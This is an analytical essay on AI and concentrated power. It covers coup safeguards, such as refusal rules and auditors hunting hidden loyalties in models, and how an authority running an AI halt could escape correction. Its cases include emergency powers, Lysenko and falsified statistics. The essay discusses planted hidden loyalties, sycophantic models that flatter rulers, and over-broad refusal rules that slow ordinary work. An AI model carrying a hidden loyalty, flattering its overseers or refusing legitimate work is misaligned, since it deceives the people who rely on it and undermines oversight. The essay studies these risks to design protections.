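Forethought first proposes rules on what AI may do. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around a developer's security or plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system. Government AI should not serve a political party. No single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies should develop their systems using AI from several independent suppliers. Companies could write such rules into the documents that describe how their models should behave and into their contracts with governments.

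Good rules for when AI should refuse to help with a coup would be hard to write. Some steps towards a coup may be legal, and lobbying for power looks much like lobbying for a legitimate cause. Rules that made AI refuse too often would slow ordinary work, giving a leader an excuse to remove them. Forethought wants companies to keep records and review them over time, since someone's aims might become clear only after many harmless-looking requests.

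Independent auditors would then check whether models obey the rules. To find a hidden loyalty, they would need access to the model's internals, its training data and preferably the code and records of how the company made it. Companies would also need security that protects against their own senior executives, which is awkward for security teams to build because they report to those executives.

Using several auditors helps only if they work in different ways. Suppose three auditors each have a 60% chance of finding a hidden loyalty. If their results are independent, at least one will find it about 94% of the time. If they all use the same method, they may all miss it for the same reason and do no better than a single auditor.

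The third safeguard is to share access to the strongest AI. Forethought would ideally give the public the systems that help with general strategy and analysis. Where that is too dangerous, it would give access to many people inside the project, the project's auditors, the executive branch and the legislature. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar also supported giving several branches of government access to the best systems. A legislature could then use AI as good as the president's to examine what the president's AI was doing.

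Giving more bodies access to a dangerous model creates more places from which someone could steal or misuse it. Sharing may also leave a large imbalance in computing power. A congressional committee with the president's model but a thousandth of the president's chips could run only a thousandth as many copies, so it might be able to audit a few important decisions but not an entire government.

### Whether leaders could simply remove them

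The people these safeguards are meant to restrain are the ones best placed to remove them. A chief executive can rewrite a model's rules and dismiss the auditors, and a president can replace an agency's head. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could undo many of its proposals but thinks they would still substantially reduce the risk.

Some safeguards need more than one person's consent to remove. For instance, a government can't rewrite a company's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would lose by giving up their access or their share in decisions. This protection is limited, because a government that can make a company cut off its customers also has ways to renegotiate a contract, and it disappears if the company's leader is part of the plan. But removing an audit or locking out a legislature would at least alert everyone else, and they might still have time to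 act.

Safeguards that make a coup slow to prepare could prevent opportunistic attempts even if they couldn't stop the most determined plotters, because many people who would seize power if it were easy would never work for years to make it possible. A president who finds that the army's AI will obey any order might be tempted to use it in a crisis. A president who first had to replace the suppliers, get rid of the auditors and retrain the AI would have many chances to reconsider, and many people would see what was happening.

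Safeguards against such a coup have to be in place before AI can help much with one, which could be soon if the forecast in *AI 2027* is right. Forethought hopes that powerful people will agree to safeguards while nobody knows who will end up in a position to seize power, since almost all of them would lose if somebody else did. That argument will become less persuasive to anyone who begins to expect to win. While the leading companies remain so closely matched, none of their chief executives can be confident of winning, but a head of government with authority over all of them might be.

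## How accountability weakens and errors go uncorrected

Control over AI development can escape correction without a coup. An agency, a company or a treaty council could openly gain the power to halt development, and for good reasons. It could then become harder to correct each year as the official state of emergency outlasts the danger, outside experts lose access, no rival system remains for comparison, and its advisers learn what it likes to hear. If it keeps developing AI itself, it may eventually stop needing the public's work and taxes.

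### From an emergency to a permanent office

People usually grant exceptional powers because of a danger, and whoever holds them usually decides when the danger has passed. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one in November 1979, when Iran was holding American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents kept renewing the emergency for more than forty years. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that decision, as President Trump did in 2019 to keep the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

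A halt on AI development could be even harder to end, because a successful halt would produce little evidence about whether it was needed. Suppose officials see a 50% chance that frontier AI is dangerous enough to justify the halt. If the halt is complete, no AI disaster will happen whether or not frontier AI is that dangerous, so after ten years without a disaster their estimate should still be 50%. To learn more, somebody would have to experiment with capable models, which the halt restricts.

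Outside experts could do some of those experiments, but the halt may well cover them too, in which case their skills would fade. After ten years of a research ban, few people outside the authority would have worked on a frontier model or taught anyone who had. If the authority then invited an independent review, it might find hardly anyone able to do it.

The holder might keep its review boards and public consultations anyway. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a 2026 review of how AI supports authoritarian practices, describes a scholarly dispute over whether authoritarian rulers mainly weaken institutions or mainly use them. A board that approves the halt every year would help the holder appear accountable.

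The next check to disappear is comparison with rivals. Once one company's AI is far ahead, no other system is good enough to check it. A worldwide authority over AI would also remove comparison between countries. If it controlled only AI, people could still emigrate, but every country would have the same AI policy, so none could show that a more careful way of resuming development worked.

### What reaches the people in charge

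Leaders who punish bad news receive less of it. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma, a term from the work of Ronald Wintrobe. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) describes a ruler who may sincerely want objective information but has no way to get it, and who is surrounded by flattery that guarantees neither loyalty nor truth. The losses compound in a large organisation. If bad news passes through five levels of officials, and each level passes it on 80% of the time, only about a third reaches the top.

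AI could replace all five levels, but it might also flatter the leader. Current models tend to tell users what they want to hear, partly because developers train them on answers that people rated highly. If the holder's own staff rate the answers, the model will learn to give answers those staff like. Human advisers differ from each other, but a thousand copies of one model would probably all slant their answers in the same direction.

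Surveillance is another way for rulers to learn what people think without asking officials. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that it will work less well than they hope. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand flagged people is a threat. A regime can raise the threshold for flagging someone to reduce false alarms, but then it misses more real threats.

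People also adapt to surveillance by using coded language and leaving their phones at home, and officials manipulate the system for their own ends. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), more repression also leaves less useful information in the data a regime uses to train its AI.

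Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI cannot remove this problem. Their arithmetic is right for a single test, but a second test with independent errors would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100. Real tests would share some errors because both would be trained on the same evasive people, so the reduction would be smaller. The argument also assumes that arresting innocent people hurts a regime politically, but it would do less harm to a regime that no longer needs its citizens' cooperation.

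### Soviet biology under Lysenko

The Soviet Union gave one school of biology the power to suppress its critics, and the damage took decades to undo. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist, promised quick harvests to a government facing hunger. He promoted vernalization, the chilling of seeds before sowing, and believed that it changed plants in ways their offspring would inherit, which geneticists already knew was false.

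In 1929 several experts called vernalization promising but advised thorough tests. The Soviet government ordered farms to use it in 1931 without waiting for those tests. By 1935 the technique had proved too laborious to be practical and sometimes harmful, because fewer of the treated seeds sprouted. Lysenko blamed enemies for the failure, an explanation that appealed to Stalin.

Between 1936 and 1938 the Soviet state shot 12 of the 52 members of the national agricultural academy, and Lysenko became its president. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. Even so, universities continued to teach genetics, and biologists publicly criticised Lysenko as late as February 1948.

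Stalin ended the argument over genetics by siding with Lysenko. In October 1947 Lysenko asked him to act against the geneticists and reported on his own work with a branching variety of wheat, promising yields of 15,000 kilograms per hectare when ordinary wheat gave 700 to 800. Stalin replied within days that only Lysenko's side was scientific. He personally reviewed Lysenko's speech before the academy met in Moscow from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Only 8 of the 56 speakers at the meeting defended genetics. At the end Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, and three of the eight recanted at once. Joseph Rapoport was the only one of the eight who never recanted. The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years.

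That autumn, universities and colleges dismissed 127 teachers, 66 of them professors. In all, several thousand people lost their jobs, rank or leadership posts after the session, and at least three biologists killed themselves. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks, and laboratories lost the mutant strains they needed for experiments.

With the critics gone, errors spread to other fields. In 1950 official meetings praised a researcher who claimed to have watched cells form out of unstructured matter, and another who claimed that viruses turned into bacteria. Successes in genetics also stopped counting as evidence against Lysenko. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yield wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the 1948 session that he had followed Lysenko's school, so the official doctrine got the credit.

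Stalin had begun to lose patience with Lysenko by 1952, when he let a botanical journal publish criticism of him. But Stalin died in March 1953, and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, believed Lysenko's new promises. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. Lysenko lost the presidency of the academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser. Genetics fully returned to Soviet teaching only after the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964, sixteen years after the session. Lysenko's followers continued to lead the academy, and a tacit ban on criticising him lasted until the mid-1980s.

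Foreign science helped to end Lysenko's dominance, because the discovery of DNA's double helix made his ideas look absurd even to non-biologists. The physicists who signed the letter had some protection because the state needed their weapons. Officials had earlier dropped a plan to condemn quantum physics and relativity for the same reason, and physics institutes began to shelter genetics laboratories in 1956. Control was also looser abroad, where most East German biologists never adopted Lysenko's doctrine and Hungarians were criticising it by 1953. A worldwide authority over AI would leave no foreign laboratories free to continue research it banned, and if AI did its own research, the authority might not need independent scientists either.

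The comparison is limited because Lysenko's theory was false, whereas the people who want to halt AI development may be right, and their critics could be making the fatal mistake. A halt also doesn't require anybody to profess a doctrine, and nobody proposes enforcing one with Stalin's methods. The case shows that a government can hold on to an error that reduces harvests, even during a food shortage, but it doesn't show how likely an authority over AI is to be wrong. The Soviet government at least got new evidence from bad harvests every year, while the makers of a superintelligence might get only one warning, or none, if they are mistaken about whether it is aligned.

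### Measuring false reports

Satellite data, which governments cannot easily manipulate, can be used to check official figures. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared reported economic growth with growth in night-time light. According to a Becker Friedman Institute summary, the study used data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and ratings of how free each country was. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported higher growth than democracies. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. After twenty years at those rates, the reported economy would be about 15% larger than the real one.

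An April 2018 draft of *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* found a larger gap in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. The gap is therefore less likely to come from a harmless difference, such as how countries light their streets. Economists still dispute its size because the relationship between light and GDP varies widely between countries, and those who allow for this get markedly lower estimates. Democracies falsify figures too, and Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* cites Greek public debt and Argentine inflation as examples.

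These studies measure what governments report publicly. A dictator who publishes false figures may privately keep accurate ones, so the studies are only indirect evidence that rulers themselves are misinformed.

Famine provides more direct evidence. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a major famine, because newspapers warn the government and voters punish it for failing to act. During China's famine of 1958 to 1961, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. Sen wrote that at the worst point the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. Whether his claim holds depends on how famine and democracy are defined, and democracies also tend to be richer, which may explain part of the pattern. He acknowledged that India's free press had done much less about everyday malnutrition, which makes a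 less dramatic story.

### When rulers stop needing citizens

Even dictators who ignored public opinion have needed people to grow food, pay taxes and guard the palace. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this dependence may protect people more than elections do. It is easy to overlook because no society has existed without it.

They describe three ways in which AI could weaken it:

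- States pay for themselves largely by taxing people's work, so they have a reason to educate their citizens and keep them productive. If AI does most of the work, the state will depend on AI profits instead.
- Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the families they come from risks a revolt. AI systems would have no such families, and could also help the state stop protests before they grew.
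- People write, interpret and enforce the law. If AI took over much of this, the law could become too complex for citizens to understand or challenge without asking another AI.

States that depend on oil give some idea of what could follow. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar gave rough figures for the share of government revenue that comes from oil: about 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a healthy democracy. It may have stayed one because it had strong institutions before it found oil, or because 30% is too small a share to undermine democracy. There are too few countries here to tell which explanation is right, but the second is worrying because AI could eventually supply almost all of a government's revenue.

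Sharing out the wealth would keep people fed without restoring their influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if the state becomes the main source of everyone's income, it gains economic leverage over its citizens as they lose their leverage over the state. Unlike workers, who can strike, people who live on state payments have nothing to withhold. Hadshar expects elections to continue in countries like the United States, with candidates competing over the size of the payments while a small group makes the important decisions.

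Accountability can weaken without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, companies and states replace people with AI because competitors that do so pull ahead. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The effect of a halt on accountability would depend heavily on whether it also bound the actor or coalition imposing it. If it bound everyone, people would keep their leverage while it lasted. But an actor that stopped only its rivals would continue towards AI that can replace workers and soldiers. It would face less competitive pressure to use that AI, though doing so would still save money and provide more obedient staff.

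### Whether such rule could become permanent

Totalitarian governments have not lasted very long so far. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* finds no oppressive regime that has lasted much more than a century without changing form. War, resistance and the deaths of leaders brought them down or changed them.

In a summary of his argument on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan writes that a totalitarian state can last only if each generation of leaders finds successors who still believe in the system. As long as freer countries exist, the state must either let those successors learn about the outside world, which may destroy their faith, or fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this choice. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any political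 movement towards world government.

AI might let a dictatorship outlast its dictator, who could leave an AI in charge to pursue his aims after his death. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* likens having an AI enforce a constitution to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about what theirs means. AI could also end defection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce from that copy. Surveillance and automated weapons could suppress revolts. Caplan (2007), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, argues that revolution was never a strong check on dictators, so AI might remove less of a safeguard there than people think.

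Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the most detailed case for permanence in a report on AGI and lock-in. They concluded that institutions built from AGI could probably pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years. Part of their reasoning is that computers can correct copying errors. Suppose a regime keeps five copies of its founding values, and each has a 1% chance of corruption each year. If the regime repairs the copies every year to match the majority, the values change only when at least three copies fail in the same year, about once in 100,000 years.

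This method protects the values from accidental change, but it also preserves any mistakes they contained from the start. Human institutions, by contrast, sometimes lose their founders' errors as they slowly drift from their founders' ideas.

Estimates of the risk of lasting totalitarianism are low and very rough. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours estimates a chance below 1% that stable totalitarianism will begin in roughly the next century. It assumes that a dictator who has the technology and tries to entrench himself has only a 5% chance of success, because the rest of the world would resist. That resistance would be weaker if one actor had already stopped everyone else's AI development. If the chance of success were 20% instead of 5%, the overall estimate would be four times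 as large.

### What might still correct it

If machines do the work of soldiers and police, leaders have more to fear from their colleagues than from popular revolt. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) identifies palace coups and revolutions as the two main threats to authoritarian regimes since the Second World War. As long as several people share command of the AI, they can remove one another. But replacing a leader corrects an error only if the new leader gains by exposing it. Khrushchev, for example, kept supporting Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics, after Stalin died, and that support ended only after Khrushchev's colleagues overthrew him.

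Rivalry may also become less effective at holding a ruler accountable over time. In a model by Gilli and Li (2021), the insiders who could remove a dictator are at first unsure what kind of person he is, so he behaves well to keep their support. Once they know him, he has no reputation left to protect, so in this model better-informed insiders can lead to worse government.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Governments cannot frighten an AI system into obedience as they can a person, and automation will leave many citizens redundant and angry. The first point assumes that alignment fails, and people would gain little if a dictator lost power to an AI that nobody controlled. The second depends on what angry citizens can do once the state doesn't need them. An interview in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* points out that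 AI can help citizens too, but an actor or coalition that had stopped everyone else's AI development would have much better AI than those citizens.

An honest AI adviser might be a badly informed ruler's best hope of learning the truth. It would have no career or family to protect, and it could tell him that the harvest figures were false without going through five levels of officials. But he would have to want honest advice and let somebody train the adviser to contradict him. Even then, it would mainly correct what he considers errors, because it could warn him that a policy was failing but couldn't make him care about the people the policy harmed.

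Rulers do have reasons to want the truth. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach and Luo, 2022) argues that a dictator who can adjust punishments precisely enough can reduce or even eliminate his lack of information. In a related model, from *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2022), a government limits its censorship so that it stays informed. A later paper, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), is less optimistic about very repressive regimes, where neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how popular the ruler is, and he has only unattractive options.

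Stalin spared physics because he needed the bomb, but he let Lysenko destroy Soviet genetics even though he also needed wheat. A failed bomb test would have been obvious, whereas Lysenko could blame a bad harvest on enemies or the weather. Judging whether an AI system is safe is probably more like judging Lysenko's methods than testing a bomb, because a safety test that finds no problem may have missed one.

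### Devices that preserve correction

The designers of a halt could try to build in safeguards for correcting errors. The table compares four such safeguards, assuming that whoever holds control later wants to remove them.

| Device | How a holder could defeat it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Renew the power or declare a new emergency | Only a body that the holder doesn't appoint can renew it |
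| Independent replication of safety research | Withhold models, chips or licences | The researchers have their own chips under another government |
| Split authority | Fill every post with allies | Each part controls something that the others need |
| Protected dissent | Punish critics quietly, or ignore them | Critics can leave for somewhere the holder can't reach |

An expiry date does little to limit a power if the holder can renew it alone, as the president could with the US national emergency declared in 1979. If an AI authority's powers lapsed unless several legislatures voted to continue them, the authority would have to persuade those legislatures. The check would be stronger if the legislatures also had to renew the authority's budget and supply its inspectors. But an authority with its own income from AI could ignore the budget vote because it wouldn't need the money, just as oil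 states can ignore taxpayers.

Splitting authority over a halt can make a mistaken one easier or harder to end, depending on how many bodies must agree to lift it. Suppose five bodies share the decision. Each has a 50% chance of recognizing that a halt has become a mistake and a 10% chance of wrongly judging a necessary halt to be one. If all five must agree, they will lift a mistaken halt only 3% of the time. If any one of them can lift it, they will end a mistaken halt 97% of the time, but also a necessary one 41% of the time. If a simple majority is enough, they will end a mistaken halt 50% of the time and a necessary one about 1% of the time. These figures assume that the five judge independently, which they won't if the holder appoints them all or if they rely on the same AI for advice.

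People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will accept a high risk of prolonging a mistaken halt to avoid ending a necessary one, so they will want lifting it to require unanimity. MIRI's draft comes close to this, since the United States and China would both have to agree before development restarted. People who are more afraid of whoever holds control over AI development will want the halt to be easier to lift. Both groups could support independent replication, because it improves everyone's judgement without lifting the halt. But the researchers would need fairly capable models, which thieves could steal.

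A law or treaty alone would not protect any of these devices from a determined power holder. They last when someone else controls something the power holder needs, as the Soviet physicists did in 1955. Member states could keep that kind of leverage over an AI authority by supplying its chips and electricity themselves and keeping their own inspectors. They would have to insist on this while the authority still needed their consent to exist.

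Protecting dissent also requires giving dissenters somewhere to work. Soviet geneticists could rebuild their field partly because physics institutes had taken some of them in and colleagues abroad had continued the research. Under a worldwide ban, governments would have to create such a place deliberately, for example a licensed laboratory that answered to different governments than the inspectors did and was free to publish its objections. The holder could still try to close it, but the other governments would at least see this happen while they still had some leverage.
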